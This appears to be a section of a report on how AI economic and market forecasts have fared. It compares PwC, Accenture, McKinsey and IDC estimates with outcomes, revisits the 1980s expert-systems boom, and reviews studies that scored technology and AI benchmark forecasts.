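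In its April 2018 deal with the AI industry, the UK government (2018) used a different number, describing AI as a £232 billion opportunity by 2030, or 10% of GDP. FE News' *Artificial Intelligence could add £232bn to UK GDP by 2030* shows that this was PwC's estimate. If Accenture's gain of about 25% in 2035 built up evenly, it would be about 18% in 2030, nearly twice PwC's figure. The change of source therefore changed the size of the expected gain as well as the date.

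Some statements kept the condition. On the day of the deal, the digital minister Margot James said that AI could add 10% to GDP "if adoption is widespread" (James, in *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*). A year later, the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) listed "Add £232Bn to the UK economy by 2030", and its only remaining sign of uncertainty was a heading about the UK's potential.

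The government also presented the £232 billion alongside research funding and claims about industrial productivity, although PwC expected productivity to contribute the smaller part of the gain. FE News reports that most of it would come from consumers buying more varied, more personalised and cheaper products. For Northern Europe, which includes Britain, PwC attributed only 2.3 percentage points of a 9.9% gain to productivity.

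India's government relied on Accenture more directly. In 2018 its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published the discussion paper *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which cites Accenture's estimate that AI would raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035 and acknowledges the firm's "special contribution". NITI Aayog also adopted Accenture's central assumption, stating as fact that AI "is emerging as a new factor of production".

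Accenture's original estimate was more cautious than NITI Aayog's citation of it. Accenture's *Artificial intelligence could add $957 billion to Indian economy* (2017) says that AI has the potential to raise growth by 1.3 percentage points and income by 15% in 2035. According to Business Standard's *AI could help add $957 bn to Indian economy*, these gains depended on the right investments, and Accenture found that India lagged on key indicators of AI development. NITI Aayog discussed India's weaknesses elsewhere in its paper, but quoted the growth figure without mentioning that it depended on investment.

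The strategy also presented PwC's estimates as government forecasts of the size of the AI industry. NITI Aayog wrote that China and the UK expected 26% and 10% of their GDP in 2030 to be "sourced from AI-related activities and businesses". These figures match PwC's estimates of how much higher each country's GDP would be with AI than without it. A 26% increase over the baseline makes up 21% of the resulting total. PwC also expected the gains to appear across the economy, especially in health care and education, not only in AI businesses.

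Repeating a forecast sometimes made it smaller. Swarajya's *AI can potentially add 1.3 per cent to GDP by 2035* presents an increase in the growth rate as an increase in GDP, which is less than a tenth of the 15% that Accenture estimated. The article also reports that NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, had written to ministries citing Accenture's $957 billion for India and PwC's $15.7 trillion for the world, which come from unrelated models. PwC had no suitable data for India, so it placed the country in a "rest of world" region and assumed no adoption of AI there, only gains from trade with countries that used it.

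A later Indian estimate tripled without any change in the analysis. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025) puts the gain from AI at $500 billion to $600 billion by 2035. Its expert council included two McKinsey partners, and AI Spectrum India's *NITI Aayog's new AI report projects $600 billion GDP boost by 2035* says the report used McKinsey's analysis.

Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Add $1.4-$1.7 Trillion to GDP by 2035* reports that India's GDP would reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 at its current growth rate of 5.7% a year, and $8.3 trillion at the government's goal of 8%. Faster adoption of AI across industries would close 30% to 35% of this $1.7 trillion gap, or $510 billion to $595 billion, but the headline attributes almost the whole gap to AI. In October 2025 the government's Press Information Bureau also said that AI could add $1.7 trillion to the economy by 2035.

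An official who takes that figure at face value would expect AI to provide all the extra growth India needs to reach its goal, but NITI Aayog expected AI to provide about a third of it.

### Estimates that have come due

Few of the large estimates have reached their target year. One exception is McKinsey's 2013 estimate of $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year in 2025 for the automation of knowledge work. The firm's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, wrote in *Are you ready for the second machine age?* that this automation "will generate" more than $5 trillion in 2025, but later in the article cautioned that the economic potential of such technologies was "exactly that – potential".

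Nobody has measured the value of automated knowledge work in 2025, so no error ratio can be calculated for the estimate, but AI spending provides a rough check. IDC's figures imply that the world spent about $430 billion on AI in 2025, including hardware. To reach $5.2 trillion, each of those dollars would have had to produce about $12 of value within the year, even though much of the money went on data centres that had barely begun to operate. Some automation uses ordinary software that IDC does not count as AI, so AI spending would not have had to produce all of that value. Even so, the estimate was probably much too high for 2025.

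McKinsey did check its estimate for a related technology, the Internet of Things (sensors and machines connected to computer networks). In 2015 it estimated that the technology could be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year in 2025. Using the same method, Chui, Collins and Patel (2021) estimated in *The Internet of Things* that users had obtained $1.6 trillion of value in 2020, towards the lower end of the range of scenarios McKinsey had mapped out in 2015.

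Reaching the bottom of the original range would have required growth of about 20% a year from 2020 to 2025, and reaching the top would have required 47%. Chui and colleagues also estimated a value of $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion for 2030. Constant growth from 2020 to that range would put the 2025 value at $3.0 trillion to $4.5 trillion, which suggests that the outcome for 2025 was near the bottom of the 2015 range or below it. The upper estimate for 2030 is only 14% higher than the old upper estimate for 2025.

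Use in homes grew faster than McKinsey expected, but use in factories, shops and vehicles grew more slowly. McKinsey had expected the most value in factories, yet 70% of manufacturers had not got beyond pilot projects. The forecasters had overestimated how quickly organisations could change. Chui and colleagues attributed the shortfall to organisational problems, cost, cybersecurity, difficult installation and devices that could not work together, and considered the technology generally good enough.

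This check is limited because the $1.6 trillion is McKinsey's own estimate and relies on experts' judgement of how many users had adopted each application and how much they gained. It also includes benefits to consumers that GDP leaves out. McKinsey warns that it did not adjust its estimates for risk and that the values of different applications partly overlap. Even so, it published a figure that made its earlier work look optimistic and explained why. Neither PwC nor Accenture appears to have done the same for its GDP estimates.

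### An interim test of PwC's 14%

PwC's forecast is for 2030, but its baseline allows an interim test. Without new AI, PwC expected world GDP to grow 3.0% a year at constant prices, from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030. Adding the forecast $15.7 trillion gain from AI raises the growth rate to 4.0%. If that gain built up evenly, AI would have made the world economy a little over 8% larger by 2025 than it would otherwise have been.

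World output grew by about 2.6% a year from 2016 to 2025 at market exchange rates, the measure PwC used. In 2025 it was therefore about 3% to 4% below PwC's path without AI, and about 11% below the path with AI's gain spread evenly over the years.

The pandemic explains most of the shortfall from the baseline. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by about 6% in 2021, which left it about 3% lower than after two years of normal growth. Over the other seven years, growth was slightly below 3%, close to the rate PwC expected without AI, so the national accounts contain no sign of an extra 8% of output.

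This does not refute the estimate, because PwC expected the gain to build unevenly. It assumed that adoption would follow an S-shaped curve, rising markedly around 2021 or 2022, and that the benefits of new products would come later than the productivity gains, because new firms need time to enter a market. By 2025 the expected gain might have been several percentage points below 8%. PwC also stated that its estimate assumed nothing else would change, and that future growth figures might not reflect it directly. Wars, higher interest rates and trade disputes have all affected growth since then, and nobody can say exactly how much.

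Another difficulty is that the forecasts' baselines may already include some of AI's effect. PwC assumed that technology would keep improving at its historical average rate, to which earlier uses of AI had already contributed, and acknowledged that it could not say exactly how much of AI's effect would be additional. The problem is more obvious in a 2017 McKinsey estimate. According to PwC's summary, McKinsey expected automation to add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points to annual growth for 50 years, but did not say whether this would come on top of the 1.8% productivity growth expected from past trends. If AI only replaces older sources of growth as they fade, it could be important without raising total growth above its previous trend.

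GDP also leaves out some of what PwC counted as a gain. Statistical offices' price indices capture only part of the benefit when consumers can choose from more products or get one that suits them better, and GDP mostly omits the value of free services. About half of PwC's estimate depends on personalisation, so consumers could benefit roughly as PwC expected without much change in published GDP. This defence is limited, because PwC presented its estimate as a gain in GDP and governments quoted it as one.

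PwC included only uses of AI that people had already conceived of by 2017 and left out later waves of the technology. If generative AI now raises growth, the outcome could match PwC's number for reasons its economists did not model.

### What US productivity can show

The United States offers a more specific test. PwC expected North America's gains from higher productivity to grow quickly and peak around 2025. If those gains had reached 6.7% of GDP by 2025, the level PwC projected for 2030, they would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth since 2016.

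US labour productivity grew by roughly 2% a year from the end of 2019 to 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. The half-point increase is not much smaller than the one PwC expected. But AI is unlikely to explain much of it, because few companies used AI during most of those years. In the EU, for example, only 8% did in 2023. The pandemic also distorted the figures by closing many low-productivity services in 2020, which raised average output per hour.

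Productivity growth routinely varies by more than 0.7 percentage points from one year to the next, so strong growth in 2025 or 2026 would not show that AI was responsible. Researchers would need to find faster growth in the industries and companies that use AI most, after accounting for the possibility that successful companies adopt it first.

Building AI systems adds to GDP before anyone uses them productively. Data centres count as investment, and Goldman Sachs estimated that AI investment would equal 1.8% of US GDP in 2026. Imported chips reduce the effect, since GDP excludes imports. The consultancies forecast gains from using AI, and policymakers could easily mistake faster growth during a construction boom for those gains. The boost from construction would fade if companies stopped increasing their investment.

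### Acemoglu's lower estimate

The best-known criticism of the large forecasts comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in Project Syndicate in 2024 that neither theory nor data supported them. He limited his own estimate to ten years, arguing that most effects over that period must come from existing technologies and improvements to them.

His method relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. The gain in total factor productivity equals the share of tasks that AI automates, multiplied by the average saving in cost on those tasks:

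productivity gain = share of tasks × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimated that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for a little under 5% of tasks over the decade, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. This implies a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. GDP would rise by slightly more, roughly 1%, because companies would also invest more in equipment.

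Goldman Sachs's 7% is several times as large as Acemoglu's estimate, but the methods are more alike than the results. The consultancies multiply inputs similar to his and disagree with him mainly about how many tasks AI can do, how many of those tasks companies will find worth automating, and how much they will save. Tripling both the share of tasks automated and the savings on each would raise Acemoglu's estimate ninefold, to about 6%.

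Critics have good reasons to think Acemoglu's inputs are too low. They come from early studies, and more capable systems could do more tasks and save more on each. His formula also covers only savings on existing work, so it leaves out new products, which account for most of the gain PwC forecast, and any speed-up in scientific discovery. He accepted that effects over 20 or 30 years are basically impossible to predict with confidence, so his estimate does not rule out a large gain later.

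These replies show that the gain could be larger, but not by how much. PwC's gain from new products depends on a consumer survey and assumptions about new firms, and faster discovery would take time to affect output. Acemoglu's assumptions are at least easy to see, so a reader can change one and recalculate the result.

His article also shows how easily critics can leave out the conditions of other people's forecasts. He wrote that Goldman Sachs "predicts" that generative AI will raise world GDP by 7% over the next decade, although the bank's estimate depended on widespread adoption. He also cited McKinsey as saying that annual growth could rise by 3 to 4 percentage points until 2040. Over 16 years, 3 extra points a year would make the world economy about 60% larger than it would otherwise be. That cannot be the same gain as in McKinsey's 2023 estimate for generative AI, which was at most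 $4.4 trillion a year, or about 4% of world GDP.

The two sides' forecasts will also differ in how easy they are to test. Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.07% a year is too small to detect in national accounts, so weak growth could never confirm it precisely. But several years of much faster productivity growth in the industries that use AI would be strong evidence against it.

### PwC's newer scenarios

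PwC replaced its single headline figure with a wide range in *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025), which gives three scenarios for 2035: a gain of 15% if people trust AI and companies deploy it responsibly, 8% if there is less trust and cooperation, and 1% in a pessimistic case. The lowest scenario in the 2018 technical report was 9.8%, so the newer range includes a much weaker outcome. The top figure is nearly the same as before, but PwC has moved its date five years later, much as McKinsey did for the Internet of Things.

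The units are also unclear. PwC says that AI could raise output by up to 15 percentage points over a decade and add one point to annual growth, but raising output 15% above the baseline would take about 1.4 extra points a year. The two figures are consistent if PwC measured the 15 points against GDP at the start of the decade. For example, if the economy grew by 30% over the decade without AI and by 45% with it, output would end up 11.5% above the baseline, and annual growth would be about 1.1 points higher. If this reading is right, the new estimate for 2035 is lower than the old one for 2030.

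PwC did not say how likely each of its three scenarios was, so they are not a forecast with a margin of error, and an average of them would be meaningless. A policymaker can use them to see how much the projected contribution to GDP depends on adoption and trust.

PwC's forecast will be hard to test clearly in 2035 even if it is right. PwC removed the effects of AI from its baseline this time, but it also estimated that damage from climate change could make the world economy nearly 7% smaller than it would otherwise be. Combined with the 8% gain in the middle AI scenario, this would leave GDP almost exactly on the baseline, and neither effect would be visible from the national accounts alone.

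## Forecasts from the expert systems boom of the 1980s

Forecasts from the 1980s can be compared with what happened when a boom ended, which is not yet possible for recent spending forecasts. An expert system is a program that stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to a case, such as a faulty engine or a loan application. Companies and the US military invested heavily in expert systems during the 1980s, until many buyers found the rules too hard to write and maintain.

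The market-research firm INPUT forecast that customers would spend $885 million on AI in 1990. That was probably about three times what they actually spent, though it could be anywhere from two to nearly seven times, depending on what counts as the AI market.

### INPUT's forecasts

According to INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), customers bought $65 million of AI applications in 1984 and would buy $115 million in 1985. INPUT expected growth of about 75% a year until 1987 and 35% to 37% a year after that, an average of 50% a year between 1985 and 1990.

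INPUT's forecast covered expert systems, tools for building them and programs that interpret typed English, but not robots, computer vision or specialised hardware sold without software. The hardware alone was a large omission. Symbolics, which made computers designed for AI programming, had sales of $69 million in its 1985 fiscal year, according to Associated Press' *A Reasonable Expectation* (1986). That is more than half of INPUT's figure for the whole market.

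INPUT's analysts interviewed specialised AI vendors and some larger computer companies, and drew on more than twenty periodicals, newspapers and government reports. Their questionnaire asked vendors how fast they expected their revenue to grow. Many were start-ups that, according to INPUT, were hoping for a wave of demand to make them profitable. INPUT told readers to assume a 10% margin of accuracy, which would put 1990 spending between about $800 million and $970 million.

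The same report gives several reasons to doubt the forecast. Customers did not understand what AI was. Software could cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation that served one user. Very few systems were in operation, and maintenance could make some systems uneconomical. INPUT also warned that expert systems might "come to a grinding halt" without enough knowledge engineers, the specialists who interview experts and turn their answers into rules.

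Several of these obstacles did hold the industry back. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* attributes the slump mainly to companies' difficulty building the skills to use the software. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, whose expert system for configuring orders was the best-known success, had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. INPUT had identified the problem four years earlier, but it published only one growth forecast, with no lower one in case the obstacles proved serious.

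A year later, INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986) forecast the market in France, Italy, the United Kingdom and West Germany. Its researchers contacted 52 vendors and interviewed 127 computer users, but including users did not make the forecast more cautious. The detailed forecast was for growth from $80 million in 1986 to $750 million in 1991, or 56% a year, while the summary gave a figure of more than $800 million.

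INPUT had expected banking and finance to take off in late 1986 or 1987, but by 1989 it had evidence of slow progress there. *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (White, 1989) reported on interviews with 40 users of expert systems, most of them in finance. Only 43% of their applications were in production, and more of these were being tested than were in full use. The slide on users' future plans contained only the word "uncertain".

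### The Commerce Department's count

The best check on these forecasts is the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which drew on a survey of companies and universities. It estimated that the world market for AI systems was about $900 million in 1993, including roughly $600 million in North America. Slightly over $200 million of the North American total was vendors' sales and licence fees. Most of the rest was the value of systems that the Department of Defense and large companies developed for themselves.

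The table compares these estimates with INPUT's forecast. The assessment also covered neural networks, which learn patterns from data, and fuzzy logic, a way of handling imprecise categories. Manufacturers used fuzzy logic to control appliances.

| Product | INPUT's forecast for 1990, $m | North America in 1993, with in-house systems, $m | North American vendors' sales in 1993, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
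| Expert systems and tools | 685 | 350 | 150 |
| Language systems | 200 | 64 | not given |
| Neural networks and fuzzy logic | not counted | 150 | 32 |
| Total | 885 | about 600 | just over 200 |

In 1993, vendors' sales were 23% of INPUT's forecast, or 68% with in-house systems included. Even these percentages overstate the forecast's accuracy, because the market had three extra years to grow. Comparing the forecast with the world total of $900 million would overstate it far more. The two figures are almost identical, but the world total covers a later year, a larger area and much work that nobody sold.

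According to the assessment, vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, which implies growth of about 15% a year. At that rate, vendors' sales in 1990 would have been roughly $130 million. If in-house development grew at the same pace, the North American total would have been about $400 million.

- Counting only vendors' sales, the error ratio is 0.15, and the market fell short of the forecast growth by 32% a year.
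- Counting in-house systems as well, the ratio is 0.45, and the shortfall is 15% a year.
- Counting in-house systems but only the products INPUT counted, the ratio is about 0.3.

The last ratio is the fairest single estimate. INPUT forecast customer spending, including spending on custom systems that contractors built for the Department of Defense. The Commerce Department probably counted many of those systems as in-house work. INPUT did not specify a region, but all the vendors it profiled were American.

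The European forecast seems to have been too high by a similar margin. The Commerce Department's figures imply a market of about $300 million outside North America in 1993, including Japan and in-house systems. INPUT had forecast $750 million for four European countries in 1991.

A trade newsletter's estimates support the low figure for American vendors. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) put the income of US expert system tool vendors, including consulting, at $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989. Its editors admitted that their method was less than scientific and that no specific number was likely to be correct. They noted that the research firm Ovum's figures were about twice theirs, and suspected that Ovum had ignored discounts and site licences. Even if doubled, the vendors' 1990 sales would be only about 30% of INPUT's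 forecast.

The newsletter also scored its own predictions for 1989, rating eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. Most were statements such as "The overall market will grow slowly". Its numerical forecasts were less accurate. It had forecast sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools and 400 mainframe tools, but vendors sold about 4,500 and 237. It then predicted several prosperous years for the surviving vendors and declared that "the AI winter is over".

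The Commerce Department found that four publicly held vendors had lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. Yet it estimated that 70% to 80% of the Fortune 500 used AI to some degree. A forecaster in 1985 would have been right to predict wide adoption but wrong to predict large sales or profits.

The department's own figures are survey estimates. The AI companies it surveyed had an interest in the conclusions, because they relied on the government for about 75% of their research funding and wanted it to continue. That is more of a reason to doubt claims such as tenfold productivity gains than to doubt the sales figures, which were unflattering to the industry. The department described its statistical tracking of AI as "inadequate to develop informed policy options".

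### Other forecasts for the 1990s

In 1983 another research firm, International Resource Development, forecast that AI revenue would grow from $70 million that year to $8 billion in ten years, according to a magazine item reprinted by Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*. The Commerce Department's world total for 1993 was $900 million, about a ninth of the forecast (an error ratio of 0.11). The firm counted hardware and the department counted systems, so the true ratio may be higher. The forecast implied growth of 61% a year for a decade, while growth from $70 million to $900 million is 29% a year, which is still fast by most standards.

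Some forecasters were more cautious. Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983), consultants at the British firm Butler Cox, concluded that expert systems were at a primitive stage and would not revolutionise data processing in the next five years. They were right. They had no vendor revenue to project and relied on their judgement of the technology.

Enthusiasm moved to other kinds of AI when expert systems disappointed. Tech Monitor reported that Market Intelligence Research expected the market for neural networks and fuzzy logic to grow almost 65% a year, from just over $300 million in 1991 to nearly $10 billion by 1998. At that rate, the world market would have passed $800 million by 1993. The Commerce Department put North American spending on both technologies that year at $150 million, including in-house work. The two figures are not directly comparable because fuzzy logic was more popular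 in Japan, but the forecast was probably already far too high by 1993.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The most influential expectations of the period concerned Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched in 1982. Its researchers set out to build computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) lists a cost of 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and a staff of around 100 young engineers.

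In a 1983 book, Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested massively in expert systems. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, points out that Feigenbaum had co-founded two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. His warning may have been sincere, but those companies stood to gain if the government acted on it.

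Governments responded quickly. Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983, and European countries set up a joint research programme called ESPRIT. In the United States, an industrial consortium formed to counter the Japanese threat, and the military research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative.

INPUT's 1985 list of growth factors began with the perceived Japanese threat and also included military funding, so its forecast relied partly on governments continuing to act on a prediction about Japan. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the initiative's best-known project, a self-driving military vehicle, and later shifted its computing research towards numerical work. In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, had described a similar outcome, including the failure of the vehicles and a collapse in AI funding, as an unlikely worst case.

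Evaluators of the Japanese project reached very different conclusions depending on the test they used. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged it "an outstanding success" as science. He wrote that it would be a total failure by an economist's test, because its economic impact at that point was probably close to zero, but he thought this was the wrong test for basic research. He had known the project's leaders since 1979 and shared their belief in logic as a basis for computing, so he was not a detached judge. The project's official final evaluation, completed by a working group in 1993, compared the technology with earlier methods and the original goals, and concluded that trial applications had demonstrated its advantages in practice.

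Whether the project missed its goals depends on what they were. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it was meant as basic research for the benefit of all countries and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. But Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, quotes his own description from ten years earlier, which gave the ultimate goal as developing systems for the major computer applications of the next decade. Western governments therefore had reason to expect products, even if the organisers mainly wanted research. Like China's planners, the project's defenders could claim success by a definition that outsiders had not been using.

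The prediction of Japanese dominance did not come true in the period it covered. The United States still had over 60% of the world AI market in 1993, according to the Commerce Department. Even so, the assessment warned that the American lead was eroding and described a new ten-year Japanese computing programme. Of the 34 companies that answered its question on international standing, 27 said that the lead was eroding or that the United States was losing ground in most areas.

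Japan did use the technology that had inspired the fears. An American panel chaired by Feigenbaum found few barriers to introducing expert systems in Japanese companies, Stanford University News Service reported. One company estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year, which would not appear as sales in any market forecast.

### How the boundary moved after the boom

The research firm BCC put the AI market at $11.9 billion in 2002 and expected it to exceed $21 billion by 2007, according to McKellar's *Artificial intelligence*. McKellar compares the 2002 figure with the Commerce Department's $900 million for 1993. Taken literally, the two figures imply growth of about 33% a year during what *Communications of the ACM* describes as a two-decade slump.

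The later figures are even harder to reconcile. IDC put the market at nearly $8 billion in 2016, a third less than BCC's figure for 2002. BCC probably counted far more products than IDC, since the AI market is unlikely to have shrunk over 14 years that ended with a revival of interest in neural networks. BCC's market included decision support systems, a broad category of software that helps managers analyse information, and BCC expected the strongest growth to come from adding AI to existing business applications.

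In 1986 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little estimated that "thinking" computers would be a $126 billion business by 2005. At the growth rate BCC expected, even its generous count of the AI market would have reached only about $17 billion that year, or 13% of the forecast.

Companies can also stop calling a product AI. In 1986, INPUT predicted that AI products would merge with other software and that the separate market would fragment. The Commerce Department observed in its assessment that AI had partly "lost identity as a distinct product". *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives a later example, in which Oracle and other database companies built rule processing, the core of an expert system, into their products. Buyers still paid for it, but few analysts would have counted the money as AI spending.

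What counts as the AI market therefore seems to change with fashion, since vendors have a reason to use the AI label during a boom and drop it afterwards. If so, the outcomes used to score the 1980s forecasts are somewhat too low, and those used to score recent forecasts are somewhat too high. INPUT's overestimate and IDC's underestimates are real, but they are probably smaller than they appear from the raw ratios.

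In-house systems also distort the count. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst who covered the industry in the 1980s recalls a United Airlines employee saying in 1984 that an in-house pricing system earned the company more than $100 million a year. The analyst at first assumed the employee was mistaken, and nobody seems to have confirmed the figure. If the figure was right, that one system earned more each year than INPUT thought customers had spent on all AI applications in 1984.

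### What one boom can teach

Critics of current AI forecasts often cite the expert systems boom because it ended badly. The boom proves that forecasters can overestimate AI spending by a large factor, which might otherwise seem unlikely given IDC's ten underestimates. But estimating how often this happens would require a sample of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out. Senator, who draws lessons from the expert systems boom, also cites the internet as a boom that eventually met expectations.

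The collapse was also less severe than its reputation suggests. The sellers' profits and the specialised computers failed, and growth fell short of the expected 50% a year, but vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. The case therefore doesn't show that AI sales fall after a boom.

The AI market of the 1980s was smaller than today's and financed differently, which limits the comparison. Research laboratories bought most of the specialised hardware then, in small numbers, whereas Senator notes that some of the world's richest corporations now supply such hardware. The Department of Defense was the largest single user of AI in 1993, and its budget decisions could damage the whole industry. Spending now depends more on a few cloud companies. Their plans are far larger than any 1980s vendor's, so a reversal would have much wider effects.

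The lessons from INPUT's specific mistakes are easier to apply to current forecasts than the general story of boom and bust. Its analysts asked sellers how fast sales would grow, listed serious obstacles, and published a single forecast in which those obstacles had little effect. Readers of a current forecast can check whether its analysts did the same, and can ask for an estimate that assumes the listed obstacles persist, which INPUT's clients did not have in 1985.

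## Large studies of technology forecasts and forecasters

A large sample of forecasts can show how often forecasts fail, which the records of a few forecasters such as IDC, PwC and INPUT can't. It gives a base rate, the share of its forecasts that came true, and it includes forecasts that nobody remembers. In 2014, for example, journalists praised the accuracy of predictions that Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier, but few journalists look up the failed predictions of people they have never heard of. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, knew of no numerical check of Asimov's predictions.

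Studies that scored larger samples of forecasts found success rates between 14% and about 80%, depending on how far ahead the forecasters looked, which field they wrote about and what the researchers counted as a success. One study compared predicted dates with actual ones and found that forecasters expected events too early about as often as too late. Since 2021, AI forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, probably because it has been unusually fast and not because forecasters are always too cautious.

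### Forecasts of technology in general

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes affected the accuracy of forecasts from government documents and other sources. Each forecast gave a year in which some event would happen. They scored the forecasts themselves, which sometimes meant interpreting a vague statement. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the stated year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013.

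Kott and Perconti report that about 38% to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at eleven years or more. The allowed error grew with the horizon, from 1.5 years for a 5-year forecast to 4.5 years for a 15-year forecast, so long forecasts were not judged more strictly. The study also excluded horizons beyond 20 years as outliers, so the 14% is not the result of a few forecasts about the distant future.

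PwC's GDP estimate and China's final AI target, both published in 2017 for 2030, fall in the long-term group. The 14% figure applies to them only loosely, because Fye and colleagues scored forecasts of when events would happen, not of the size of markets or economies.

Of the nine attributes, only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, produced the most accurate forecasts. Methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts of events that did happen, whether or not on time. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

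Forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often. The similar success rate is mildly reassuring about their accuracy, but less so about how they were scored, because vague forecasts leave more to the scorer's judgment. One example of a vague forecast is China's target for a "core AI industry", a term nobody had defined.

Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though the reason is unclear from the data. An earlier study had found much the same. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in a 1967 book as "very likely" before the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists rated each forecast, and those it judged good and timely counted as hits.

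The panel judged fewer than half of the 1967 forecasts correct, although the list had labelled them "very likely". It judged about 80% of the forecasts for computers and communications correct, but no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, materials and health. Albright suggested that forecasters did better on computing because it had already begun a long run of rising capability and falling cost by 1967, which gave them a trend to follow.

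Kott and Perconti found a similar gap in military technology. They chose five publications from 1990 to 2000 that described ground warfare in 2020, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as the forecast that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army scored the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave special weight to those who knew the field best.

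The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.95 for sensors, 0.94 for cyber and electronic warfare, and 0.50 for weapons that fire at visible targets. Technologies for gathering and processing information averaged 0.87 together, compared with 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though it is based on only 81 statements.

The 0.76 is far above Fye's 14% mainly because the two studies judged forecasts by different standards. In Kott and Perconti's study, a forecast needed one working system anywhere in the world by 2020, and a system from 1999 counted as much as one from 2019. Forecasters did not have to name the right year or predict that armies would buy the system. Kott and Perconti also excluded statements too vague to assess, which probably removed some weak forecasts.

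Kott and Perconti acknowledge a larger omission in not counting the technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. One of those could hurt a defence ministry more than a predicted weapon that never appeared. Kott was the chief scientist and Perconti the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, which does the kind of long-term research that such forecasts would guide, so they had some interest in finding the forecasts useful.

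Under the most generous measure, 89% of the statements counted as successes because each pointed to a direction of research that had advanced and still attracted investment. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposes a similar test, arguing that a forecast is valuable if it leads to better decisions, even if it is inaccurate. That argument is reasonable, but the 89% is weak evidence for it, because Army planners may have funded a line of research on the forecasters' recommendation, just as a government can help to meet its own target.

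Annual lists of predictions are also convenient to study because they are published before anyone knows the result. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) uses MIT's magazine *Technology Review* as a case study in holding public forecasters to account. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions from the year before as hits, partial hits or misses, so its success rate depends on how a reader counts the partial hits. One of its misses for 2025 was a forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

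### Forecasts of AI

The best-documented forecasts of AI come from tournaments and panels whose organisers fix the questions in advance. Many of the questions concern benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems. Forecasters underestimated progress on these from the start. *AI forecasting two years in*, a retrospective on commissioned forecasts, reports that after one year the actual scores were in the far upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

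In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 169 people, some of them experts in the fields concerned and the rest superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events. The results of the first 38 of its 172 questions are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

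A hit here is a matter of degree, since participants gave probabilities and the institute looked at how much probability they had assigned to what happened. For AI it was not much:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
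| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule.

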